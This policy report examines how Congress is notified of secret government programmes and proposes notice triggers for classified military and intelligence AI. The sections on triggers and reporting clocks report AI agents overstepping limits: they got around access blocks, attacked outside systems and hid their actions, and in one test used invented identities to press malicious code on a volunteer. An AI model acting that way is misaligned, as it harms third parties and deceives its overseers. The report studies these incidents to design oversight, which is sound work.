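| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Party leaders, over a year after approval; some appropriators, in vague terms | Question or refuse the money | Soviet spies inside the project |
| Nuclear weapons and power, 1946–77 | The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, often before decisions | Shape policy, write laws, block some decisions | A senator's remarks on television; a secret paper lost on a train |
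| Iran arms sales, 1985–86 | Nobody, until the press reported them | Nothing until then | A Lebanese magazine |
| NSA surveillance, 2001–05 | A few leaders, in over a dozen briefings | Object in private | *The New York Times* |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | The worm spread, and the press later reported its origin |
| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Republican leaders before; most members after | Vote on further attacks | No plan published beforehand |
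| Capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026 | Members heard afterwards | Vote on further attacks | No plan published beforehand |

These seven cases show what can happen when Congress is or isn't told, but not how often it happens, because they are few and not a random sample. We know about them because something went wrong, the project became too famous to hide, or the whole world could see the result. If a President told eight members about an operation in 1995, and they kept quiet and it went well, the records are probably still classified.

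Even the basic record of compliance is unclear. In its 2013 survey, the Congressional Research Service left open whether presidents had generally kept to the conditions for Gang of Eight notices, and whether the eight leaders had ever decided to share a notice with the full committees.

### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb project is probably the closest precedent for a secret government effort to train a frontier model, because it too required huge spending on plants and staff long before anyone could use the result. President Roosevelt approved the full-scale project on 28 December 1942. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, the project eventually cost more than $2 billion, although the report Roosevelt received that month itemised only $500 million.

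Most members of Congress voted for the Manhattan Project's funding without knowing what it was for. In *Manhattan district*, a secret memorandum to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, his deputy Robert Patterson (1945) wrote that the money came from the budget of the Army's engineers and from a fund for speeding up war production. When the War Department needed more, its officials told a House appropriations subcommittee in secret session that the project accounted for the large amounts, and described it only "in a general way". Stimson had also spoken to the Speaker and other leaders early in 1944, more than a year after Roosevelt approved the project.

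By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people, members were hearing about it from their constituents, and there were rumours of great waste. Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who could find out nothing officially. Two weeks earlier, he had told another House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. When its members asked several more questions, he declined to answer them, and the members did not object.

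Albert Engel, who sat on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy. The year before, Patterson had talked him out of visiting the project, and Engel now threatened to demand an investigation. The House was due to debate the money within days. Patterson proposed to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and factories, and suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen to tour the main sites.

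Engel had leverage because a public row would have endangered the secret, but he could only use it to ask about things like housing and roads. He couldn't question whether the United States should build an atomic bomb, because nothing in Patterson's account indicates that anyone had told him it was building one. Patterson told Engel that he himself didn't know what the project was.

As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated war spending, and he wanted to visit the Manhattan Project's site near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Truman accepted Secretary of War Henry Stimson's word that the project's purpose was secret and important. He learned what the project was only after Roosevelt died in April 1945 and he became President, less than four months before the first bomb fell on Japan.

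Keeping Congress uninformed did not prevent leaks from the Manhattan Project. Aftergood (2014), who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. The worst leaks came from people the project had cleared, such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Telling more members of Congress might still have caused additional leaks.

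### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war Congress went almost to the other extreme. In 1946 it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons and power. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether Congress should create a similar committee for intelligence, calls the Joint Committee one of the most powerful committees in congressional history.

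The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed", and from 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty for its nuclear work. Other agencies had to provide any nuclear information the committee requested. The committee had about 20 staff when most standing committees could hire only ten. From 1951, the Commission had to submit any plan to share restricted data with another country to the committee and then wait 30 days.

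The joint committee insisted on hearing about matters while they were still pending, so its members could change them. Members usually secured changes by negotiating with officials, without passing a law. Admirers credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the Navy's first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals.

Other members of Congress knew far less. Stuart Symington, who served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years, reportedly did not know how many nuclear weapons the military had or where they were until he joined the joint committee in 1971.

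Symington was shocked by how close his new colleagues were to the officials they oversaw, especially to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear programme. Craig Hosmer, another member, had complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. In 1976 Common Cause, an advocacy group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it the following year, amid growing worries about reactor safety, nuclear waste and the spread of nuclear weapons.

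"Huckster" is a campaigner's word, but a good deal of evidence supports the charge. In their 1961 study of the committee, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal thought its most distinctive feature was a "positive sense of mission" to develop nuclear power. It defended the Commission's budget against the appropriations committees, urged cautious officials to expand, and used spending laws to start projects that the executive branch opposed. Early notice gave its members great influence, which they mostly used to expand what they were overseeing. Because they controlled the information, few others in Congress could argue with them.

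The right to information did not by itself make the committee powerful. The committee was fairly passive in its first three years, even though it already had that right under the same statute. In the 1950s the Commission's chair, Lewis Strauss, withheld some information on the grounds that he was also giving the President confidential advice. The intelligence committees have had the same right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s, but the Congressional Research Service questions whether they use it as effectively as the earlier committee did, or whether the phrase has lost some of its force.

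Congress also could not fully recreate the old committee. It could still require a 30-day wait, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision through a resolution the President has no chance to veto.

### Two leaks from the committee

On 1 November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the joint committee, appeared in a television debate about whether there was too much atomic secrecy. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how Johnson argued that scientists were too eager to reveal secrets, then revealed that they were trying to make a "superbomb" with a thousand times the effect of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Until then, officials and scientists had argued over the hydrogen bomb entirely in secret.

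Few people noticed Johnson's broadcast until the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page 17 days later. Johnson claimed that he had used only public sources and "simple logic". Wellerstein rejects that claim, but the rambling transcript makes him doubt that Johnson leaked on purpose. *Time* traced Washington's rumours about "the hydrogen bomb" to the broadcast.

Truman was furious and demanded that the committee stop its leaks. When he decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the bomb, he told the Commission's chair, David Lilienthal, that the public excitement left him no real alternative. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced the decision. Truman had other reasons too, since the National Security Council recommended the bomb and Congress strongly favoured it. He may have found it convenient to blame Johnson when speaking to Lilienthal, who opposed the project. The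 leak also led Truman to tighten secrecy by banning any further official statement about the bomb without his approval.

The committee's staff were involved in a second breach three years later. *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) describes how William Borden, the chief of staff, had his team compile a 91-page secret history of the hydrogen bomb. Borden wanted to show that the Commission, and especially the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had neglected or even sabotaged the work. In January 1953 his office sent a six-page extract to John Wheeler, a physicist who was helping with the history, and Wheeler lost it on an overnight train to Washington.

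The extract explained how to make a hydrogen bomb work. Security rules discouraged putting so many secrets in one document, but the staff needed them together to make their case. The full history was top secret, but the extract was marked only "secret", which meant it could go by registered post instead of under armed guard. According to Physics Today's *PT archives revisited*, Borden lost his job over the breach and came to believe, without evidence, that Oppenheimer and the Commission were behind the loss.

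Neither breach could have happened if the committee had known nothing. The second happened partly because the committee had enough staff and access to run its own investigations. Members without expert help could not have compiled such a history, but they would also have struggled to check what the Commission told them.

### The Iran arms sales

In 1985 the Reagan administration began supplying missiles to Iran, at first through Israel, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. The CIA helped with a shipment that November before the President had signed any finding. Reagan signed one in December to approve what the agency had already done. In another finding, in January 1986, he authorised further sales and told the CIA's director not to inform Congress.

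Members therefore had no chance to object until a Lebanese magazine exposed the contacts with Iran in early November 1986, almost ten months after the January finding and more than a year after the first missile shipment. The CIA's director briefed the intelligence committees later that month.

Officials said they had to keep the sales from Congress to protect the hostages. The danger was real, and the Justice Department's 1986 opinion relied on the delicacy of such negotiations. But the administration would not tell eight elected leaders about sales that the Iranians, Israeli officials and several arms dealers already knew about. It also trusted one of the main go-betweens with the secret, even though he had failed a CIA lie-detector test.

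Kidnappers released three American hostages during the arms sales to Iran, and took three more in Beirut in September and October 1986. We can't know whether members of Congress would have stopped the policy if Reagan had told them. They could at least have asked why the United States was urging its allies not to arm Iran while selling Iran weapons itself. Congress investigated afterwards, and the scandal led to the 1991 Act.

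### NSA surveillance and the Rockefeller letter

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain international communications without a warrant, including some with one end in the United States. Officials justified this by saying that one party to the communications had links to al-Qaeda or its allies.

When the programme became public in December 2005, Bush said that his officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times, and that those members had been free to approve or disapprove. In a Congressional Research Service memorandum, *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed*, Cumming (2006) compared that account with the members' own. Some said that the administration had briefed only the Gang of Eight and had forbidden them to discuss the programme even with colleagues on the intelligence committees.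 Two of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller and Representative Nancy Pelosi, said they had voiced concerns but never had a chance to approve or reject the programme. Other members who attended briefings could not recall such objections.

On 17 July 2003, Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter setting out his concerns. He wrote that he was not a lawyer or a technical expert, and that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, without consulting his staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy and made it public after the programme leaked.

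The letter is strong evidence because Rockefeller wrote it at the time, when he had no public argument to win. It is easy to read too much into it, though, because he did not ask Cheney to stop the surveillance. A supporter could also fairly reply that he had other ways to press the matter, such as going to the President, but his complaint was that he didn't know enough to decide whether to press it.

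Cumming also saw a legal problem. The law allowed briefings to be limited to the Gang of Eight for covert action, but he thought the programme looked like intelligence collection. On that view, limiting the briefings to them "would appear to be inconsistent with the law".

The administration could reply that it had to protect intelligence sources and methods, and that committee leaders had often accepted such limits. Cumming takes this reply seriously, but notes that in 1980 the Senate committee accepted only that agencies might withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of a programme in extremely rare cases. The committee did not say that agencies could hide the programme's existence from most of its members.

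The small group that was told kept the secret for about four years. *The New York Times* then revealed it, and a Justice Department lawyer later said he had been one of the paper's sources. In 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of this kind of surveillance under court supervision. Bush might therefore have got a firmer legal basis sooner by telling more members, although the 2008 votes are a poor guide to how Congress would have voted in 2003.

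### Was Congress told about Stuxnet?

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the closest of these cases to an autonomous cyber weapon because it had to find its target and act without step-by-step instructions from an operator. Malik and colleagues state that nobody briefed any congressional committee before the United States used it. They cite the journalist David Sanger, who in 2012 described the operation as an American and Israeli project that began under President Bush and continued under President Obama.

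Malik and colleagues' claim goes further than the public evidence supports. Any notice Bush gave of a covert action would have been secret, and journalists can reconstruct an operation without learning who was briefed on it, so the lack of a reported briefing doesn't show that there was none. Malik and colleagues also refer to committees, and a President who told only the Gang of Eight would not have briefed a committee.

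Other reporting gives some reason for doubt. In 2008 Seymour Hersh wrote in *The New Yorker* that Bush had signed a secret finding on Iran, aimed partly at undermining the country's nuclear programme, and that congressional leaders knew of it. Hersh did not mention a computer worm, so the leaders may have approved of the aim without hearing about the method. When Sanger's book appeared, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that she was learning more from it than she had in her job. Her complaint suggests she had been told something, but doesn't show when or how much.

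Nobody outside government seems able to say whether any member of Congress heard about Stuxnet in advance. Malik and colleagues make the broader claim that no legislature anywhere has reviewed an autonomous cyber weapon before its use, which is even harder for outsiders to establish.

### Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in 2026

The two most recent cases were military operations, so the prior notice rule for covert action did not apply. On 21 June 2025 American aircraft and a submarine attacked three Iranian nuclear sites. The Republican leaders of both chambers learned of the attack beforehand. The White House called Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, shortly before the attack but reportedly gave him few details. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, learned of it only afterwards.

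Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the next morning that the administration had notified Congress once the planes were safely out, and that this complied with the War Powers Resolution. Trump sent his written report on 23 June, within the 48-hour limit. Officials said the delay was needed to protect the mission. That is a reasonable argument for telling very few people, but it does not explain why officials could tell one party's leaders but not the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees.

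A few days later, the press obtained an early intelligence assessment that cast doubt on how much damage the strikes had done. The administration said it would share less classified information with Congress, though it had not publicly shown that the leak came from Congress. The Senate rejected a resolution that would have required its approval for further attacks on Iran.

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid on Caracas. The administration said it had told members of Congress only afterwards. Trump said Congress might have leaked the plan. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, explained the late notice by saying that the raid depended on conditions such as the weather and could have gone ahead on any of several nights. He also described the operation as largely law enforcement, with the military helping to arrest a man under indictment.

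Rubio's point about timing explains why he could not have given members a date. It is a much weaker reason to tell them nothing, because officials had been preparing the raid for months and could have described the plan to a few leaders without giving a date. The risk of a leak is a better argument, since a warning could have let Maduro escape and put the troops in danger. Officials briefed the Gang of Eight and the leaders of several other committees two days after the raid. By then Maduro was in a New York courtroom, and the main question left for members was whether to limit what the military did next.

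## Which events in an AI programme should trigger notice?

Congress would probably need several triggers for AI, because no single event marks when a system becomes important or dangerous. The most useful are the start of a programme, its first operational use, a measured jump in what the model can do, and unauthorised action against a real system. Large training runs and the removal of safeguards would work less well as triggers.

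A good trigger is an event that somebody is likely to detect and that officials cannot easily describe as something else. It also has to be rare enough that members will read the notices.

### Rules written for single operations

Most existing notice rules assume a distinct event, such as a finding or a raid. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that AI will make the government's secret decisions harder to follow. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she compares national security decisions to a black box, because secrecy hides how officials make them. Many AI systems are black boxes too, since even their programmers often cannot tell why they made a particular recommendation. An agency that uses AI in secret work creates a "double black box", and even its own officials may not fully understand how they reached a decision.

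Officials can tell Congress only what they know. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her book, Deeks warns that they may understand a system's flaws only after the fact. She also expects government lawyers to have trouble tracing the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it.

Deeks thinks Congress could adapt its existing reporting rules, such as those for covert action and cyber operations. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a mostly favourable review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) objects that such rules "presume a discrete set of identifiable actions". A system that helps commanders run a battle may operate continuously, so Congress would have to say which of its decisions or incidents require notice. Patel also asks what members would do with the information. They might want an inventory of a system's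 results, or simulations of how it works, but she doubts that they and their staff have the expertise to judge either.

AI companies face a similar problem when they supervise their own systems. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that checking each action separately is no longer enough for models that work by themselves for hours, days or weeks, because it does not show where the work as a whole is heading.

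Patel's objection is strong for a system in daily use but weaker for other stages of a programme. Approving the programme, starting a training run and installing a new version each happen on a particular day, so Congress could require notice of any of them.

### Eight triggers for one programme

Suppose the NSA takes a commercial model, trains it further on classified data and turns it into an agent that breaks into foreign networks. The table shows who would know first about each possible trigger. The numbers of notices are rough guesses for this one programme.

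| Trigger | Who would know first | Notices in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the programme | The official who approves it | One, in the first year only |
| Starting a large training run | Engineers and budget staff | Perhaps none |
| Crossing a capability threshold | Whoever tests the model | A few |
| First operational use | The officer in charge of the mission | One, or one for each new kind of mission |
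| Removing a safeguard | The engineers who switch it off | One or two, or hundreds if tests count |
| Substantial model change | The company that supplies the model | Three or four |
| Theft of the model's weights | Security staff, if anybody | Usually none |
| Unauthorised action by the system | Whoever reads the logs, or the victim | Impossible to predict |

### Before anyone uses the system

**Starting a programme** is the easiest event to identify, and Congress already uses it to trigger notice of special access and controlled access programmes. But the NSA could avoid a new notice by adding the agent to an existing programme. At that stage, members would also learn only that the NSA wanted such an agent, because nobody would yet know how well it worked.

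**A large training run** has a start date and a cost, so it avoids Patel's objection. But Congress would have to define "large" by cost or computing power, and the NSA could stay below the limit by splitting the work into smaller runs. The NSA probably wouldn't need to do this, because the company that developed the model did the expensive training before the NSA bought it. Most of the publicly known classified systems are commercial models, so this trigger could miss nearly all of them.

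An agent's capability depends on its training and also on how much computing it uses while it runs. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models. Its May 2026 paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes giving models up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text they read and write) to attack a simulated company network. AISI found that the models would probably do even better with more tokens. The NSA could therefore make its agent more effective by paying for more computing while it runs, without any new training.

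**A capability threshold** is closer to what Congress cares about. The committees might want to hear, for example, when an agent can take over a company's network without human help. But only the people who test the agent would know, and not immediately. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, typically needs at least one or two weeks for an evaluation, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

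An agency could avoid this trigger by testing late or badly. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. An agency could deliberately set a similar limit to keep its agent's measured performance below the threshold.

Congress could require the NSA's director to report each decision that a model is "covered" under the June 2026 executive order. Each decision has a date and a responsible official, so the duty would be simple to follow. The requirement would still miss a model that the agency had improved in secret, unless the director also had to assess the government's own versions.

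### Once the system is in use

**First operational use** provides a single event that can trigger notice, even for a system that then runs continuously. The officer in charge would know the date, but might describe the first months as a trial. A sensible rule would treat the trial as operational use if analysts acted on the results.

The word "first" also needs a careful definition. Deeks mentions that the Pentagon uses AI to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and, ultimately, possible targets. Such a tool might at first only count lorries and later help to select them as targets. Congress would want a notice for each new kind of mission, which might mean two or three a year, rather than for each use, which would mean thousands.

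**Removing a safeguard** is routine in testing, so it isn't always a warning sign. AISI turns off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, to find out the most that a model can do, and it calls this common practice in frontier evaluations. If every such test triggered notice, the committees might receive hundreds of notices about routine work. Limiting the trigger to operational use would avoid this, but an agency could then escape notice by ordering a model that had few safeguards to begin with. The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" suggests that this is realistic.

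A safeguard can also become inadequate without anyone removing it. AISI had long allowed some models under test to use the open internet, and later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as the models became more capable. A rule requiring notice when safeguards are removed would not have applied, because AISI's practice had not changed.

**A substantial model change** may be invisible to an agency that rents its model as a service, or show up only as a new version number. A model's name is also a poor guide to whether it has changed. AISI tested a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had the same name, and found that it could complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including the harder one, which no model had completed before.

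A company could also make 50 small changes, none of them substantial by itself. It would be better to test the agent at regular intervals and require a notice when its results had improved by a set amount since the last notice. This would combine the capability and model-change triggers. Three or four notices a year seems a reasonable number for members to read.

### Theft and unauthorised action

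A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so a foreign government that stole them could use the NSA's agent without paying to develop it. The committees should hear about such a theft quickly, and the intelligence agencies' duty to report significant failures probably requires it already. But copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the NSA might not find out for months, if ever.

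If notice required proof of theft, officials could also delay it by calling the theft "suspected" until an investigation ended. If they had to report every attempt, the committees might receive notices daily. Strong evidence that somebody has copied the weights is a more practical trigger. The rule would also have to cover theft from the company's own computers, since the company holds the original model.

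Unauthorised action by the system is the trigger with the most recent evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to hide what they had done, according to *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems.

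Government testers have had the same problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in late July in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press a volunteer into accepting the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

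AISI's test also shows how much the number of notices depends on what counts as one event. The 19 actions came from 10 of 122 test runs, and most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. A legislature could have received 19 notices, 10, or 1. One notice for each connected series of actions, with updates as investigators learned more, would be easier to follow.

An agency could also easily avoid this trigger by interpreting it narrowly. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki site, and the company knew but chose not to disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. If a rule covered only new kinds of security incident, an agency could give Congress the same explanation.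 A rule that covered any unauthorised action on a system outside the agency's control would make this harder.

### When should the clock start?

On 18 June 2026 (US time), an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

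The company found the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The count is 83 days using Australian dates, because it was already 19 June there when the breach occurred. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show what happened during that time.

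According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past agent runs. The company therefore took up to 54 days to find out, and at least another 29 to tell anyone in the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI as saying it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts".

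The notice was an email to a public inbox for security tips, which officials checked once a day. They saw it the next afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing 12 days after the notice.

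A deadline like the military's, set at 48 hours after the operation, would have expired about seven weeks before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. The deadline has to run from when somebody discovers the event. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Under that rule, Australia would have heard by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did but still 55 days after the breach.

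A deadline that starts running only once the facts are clear is much weaker, because the investigator then controls when it starts. OpenAI's rules for publishing reports of misbehaviour, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, have this weakness. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has no fixed timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case.

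An early report may be wrong or may reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. These are fair concerns, but they are mainly reasons to delay publication. Investigators could still send a committee a classified notice of what they know so far and report the rest later.

Only better monitoring can shorten the time before discovery. AISI's security staff noticed its agents' behaviour within about three days, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They were partly lucky, because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran.

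A classified programme might be worse than OpenAI at disclosing incidents. OpenAI acknowledged some of its incidents only after outsiders had reported them publicly, and a secret programme has few outsiders who could do that. If the NSA's AI agent damaged a foreign network that nobody had told it to enter, the owner might never notice, or might not know who was responsible. Australia's security agencies had not detected the Medicare breach when OpenAI told the government about it.

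Ortega also suggests a different way to define the trigger. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose serious risks such as helping with a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. Ortega designed the scheme for publicly released models, but an agency could write such a case for a classified model and give it to the committees.

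If the NSA claimed that its agent could not act outside an approved list of networks, a single attempt to reach a network not on the list would require notice, even if the attempt failed. This approach would also cover safeguards that had become inadequate. But the agency writes the claims, so it could make them vague enough that no event would ever weaken them.

### Clocks and the pace of progress

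Long reporting periods are a particular problem for AI because the systems improve so quickly. Researchers often measure progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says this length has been doubling roughly every four months, up from a previous rate of every seven. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for software tasks, or four months with Claude Mythos Preview included. In February, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for its own cyber tasks, and the next two models it reported on showed faster progress than that.

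The table shows how much the length would grow during some of the periods in Congress's rules.

| Period | Where Congress uses it | Growth if length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Sensitive military operations | 1% | 1% |
| 14 days | Significant intelligence activities | 8% | 5% |
| 30 days | Waivers for autonomous weapons | 19% | 10% |
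| A quarter | Military cyber briefings | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 180 days | Review of Gang of Eight restrictions | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| A year | Reports on autonomous weapons | 8 times | 3.3 times |

By this measure, deadlines of up to 30 days are short enough, but annual reports are much too slow, even at the older rate. Within a year, a system that could do an hour's work unaided might have a successor that could do a full day's work. An officer could then hand over a whole operation with one instruction, whereas the earlier system needed several, with a person checking the results in between.

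These figures are less precise than they look. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and the best models had reached 16 hours by May 2026. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear answers, and intelligence work is seldom like that. A model that can do tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. The trend describes the newest commercial models, so an agency that kept the same model on its classified network for a year might see little of this growth.

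Periodic reports would be more useful if they described the system in use on the day of the report as well as the one used in the operations they cover. If the NSA's AI agent entered a foreign network in January and the NSA replaced the agent's model in April, the committees would learn from a June report about the intrusion, the replacement and what the new model could do.

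## What notice rules have been proposed for military and intelligence AI?

Most of the proposals would give Congress notice within a few days after the President or the Pentagon approves a dangerous use of AI. Two would require advance notice. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require 15 days' notice before the military deploys its riskiest systems, and the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would make the spy agencies report new uses of AI while they are still considering them. Few of the proposals specify any consequence for failing to notify Congress.

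### A presidential signature for dangerous AI

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) proposed requiring the President to sign an "AI Determination", modelled on the covert action finding, before an agency uses a high-risk AI tool. The President would briefly describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that it was lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk.

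The rule would apply when an AI tool poses a significant risk of loss of life, or a foreseeable risk of serious damage to America's diplomatic or military relations if the tool became known. Deeks has in mind tools that could start a war or use force by themselves, and tools that lead directly to someone's detention or prosecution. An NSA AI agent that breaks into foreign networks would probably qualify because of the diplomatic risk, even if it could not hurt anyone.

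A President can approve a covert action today without mentioning that an AI system will carry it out, and this proposal would fill that gap. The President would also have to keep the committees informed of significant failures and changes. Deeks suggests banning uses with a "high likelihood" of influencing American politics or media, whatever their purpose. Existing law bans covert action only when it is intended to have that influence, so her ban could also stop a campaign aimed at foreign audiences whose posts were very likely to sway American readers unintentionally.

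The deadline for notice is the weakest part of Deeks's proposal. The President would notify "certain congressional committees within a short period of time" after signing, but Deeks gives no number of days, so "short" would be open to the same dispute as "timely". An agency could also start using the tool as soon as the President had signed, so Congress might be notified only after the first use.

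If requiring the President's signature proved too slow, Deeks would let Cabinet members sign determinations for their own agencies and send them to the committees that oversee those agencies. That would be easier to run, but it would remove the President's personal accountability for the decision, which is a main purpose of a finding.

Patel's objection about systems that run continuously applies mainly to the later duty to report significant changes. To give members the expertise that Patel thinks they lack, Deeks suggests in Just Security a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a permanent staff and a national security subcommittee, that would serve partly as an in-house think tank. Such a committee could come to champion the industry it oversees, as the old atomic energy committee did despite its expertise. Patel also proposes that Congress require the agencies' own AI oversight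 staff to report directly to the committees, so that members don't have to rely only on the officials running the programme.

Deeks thinks a law about procedure has a better chance of passing than a ban. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a lecture in which she argued that people generally agree on procedures more easily than on substance. She expected Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forced a larger one.

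### Questioning the people who did the review

Malik and colleagues would require notice within 72 hours after a government authorises an autonomous cyber weapon. Their rule covers systems that can start an offensive operation without a person approving it at the time, if the operation could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would go to a committee with a legal right to see classified information. For the United States, they name the two intelligence committees.

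The government would have to confirm that it had determined who deployed the system and who commanded it, and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, without handing over the underlying evidence. The public would eventually get a redacted summary.

An official could write such a notice in ten minutes even if nobody had done the review. Malik and colleagues would therefore let the committee hold closed sessions to question the technical staff who carried it out. They argue that witnesses would struggle to keep a false story consistent once members asked which records they had read and who had approved the result.

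Malik and colleagues admit that this goes against a well-known finding that legislators tend to avoid "police patrols", in which they look for problems, and prefer "fire alarms", in which they wait for somebody to complain. They intend a dated notice to work as the alarm that starts the questioning, but know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight.

Because the notice period starts at authorisation, Congress could get some prior notice. If a commander authorised an AI agent on 1 March to attack on 10 March, the committees would hear by 4 March, but they would hear afterwards if the agent attacked on the night of 1 March. One authorisation could also cover hundreds of intrusions, and the committees would get only one notice for all of them.

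Governments would object that the notice exposes military secrets. Malik and colleagues reply that it contains only confirmations and conclusions, but that is not quite right, since the range of targets may be the most sensitive fact about an operation. They exclude "purely defensive" tools to avoid discouraging them. That exclusion needs careful wording, because the Pentagon's cyber powers already cover operations abroad to defend American networks, and officials could describe an attack on a foreign server as defensive.

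The most serious weakness, which the proposal acknowledges, is that if the duty to notify began only when the government had formally established who was in command, the government could avoid it by never doing so. The proposal would tie the duty to the authorisation instead. A failure to notify would also trigger a separate duty to report, although an administration willing to ignore one duty might ignore the other.

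Malik and colleagues propose amending section 484, the law on quarterly cyber briefings, to require the Pentagon to report each AI deployment in American military operations. Those briefings go to the defence committees, but Malik and colleagues name the intelligence committees elsewhere, so Congress would have to choose between the two or include both.

### Removing exceptions from the existing rules

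Patell and Guest, by contrast, want to reassure rivals such as China that Congress would restrain a President who gained overwhelming power through AI. They worry that a rival might attack the United States to stop it from gaining that power. Most of their suggestions would tighten existing laws.

For covert action, the proposed rules would replace "a timely fashion" with a fixed period for notifying Congress, but they don't specify its length. They would also end the President's option to keep a finding from most committee members for 180 days at a time. The armed services and foreign affairs committees would be told about any covert action that plausibly amounts to a use of force, such as the CIA using an AI agent to wreck a foreign power station.

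Congress would need to draft the second change carefully, because the paragraph that lets a President renew the restriction also requires him to review it. Deleting the whole paragraph could leave him freer than before.

The main objection to a fixed notice period is that a President could sign the deadline into law and still claim a constitutional right to miss it. Notifying more people would also increase the number who could leak.

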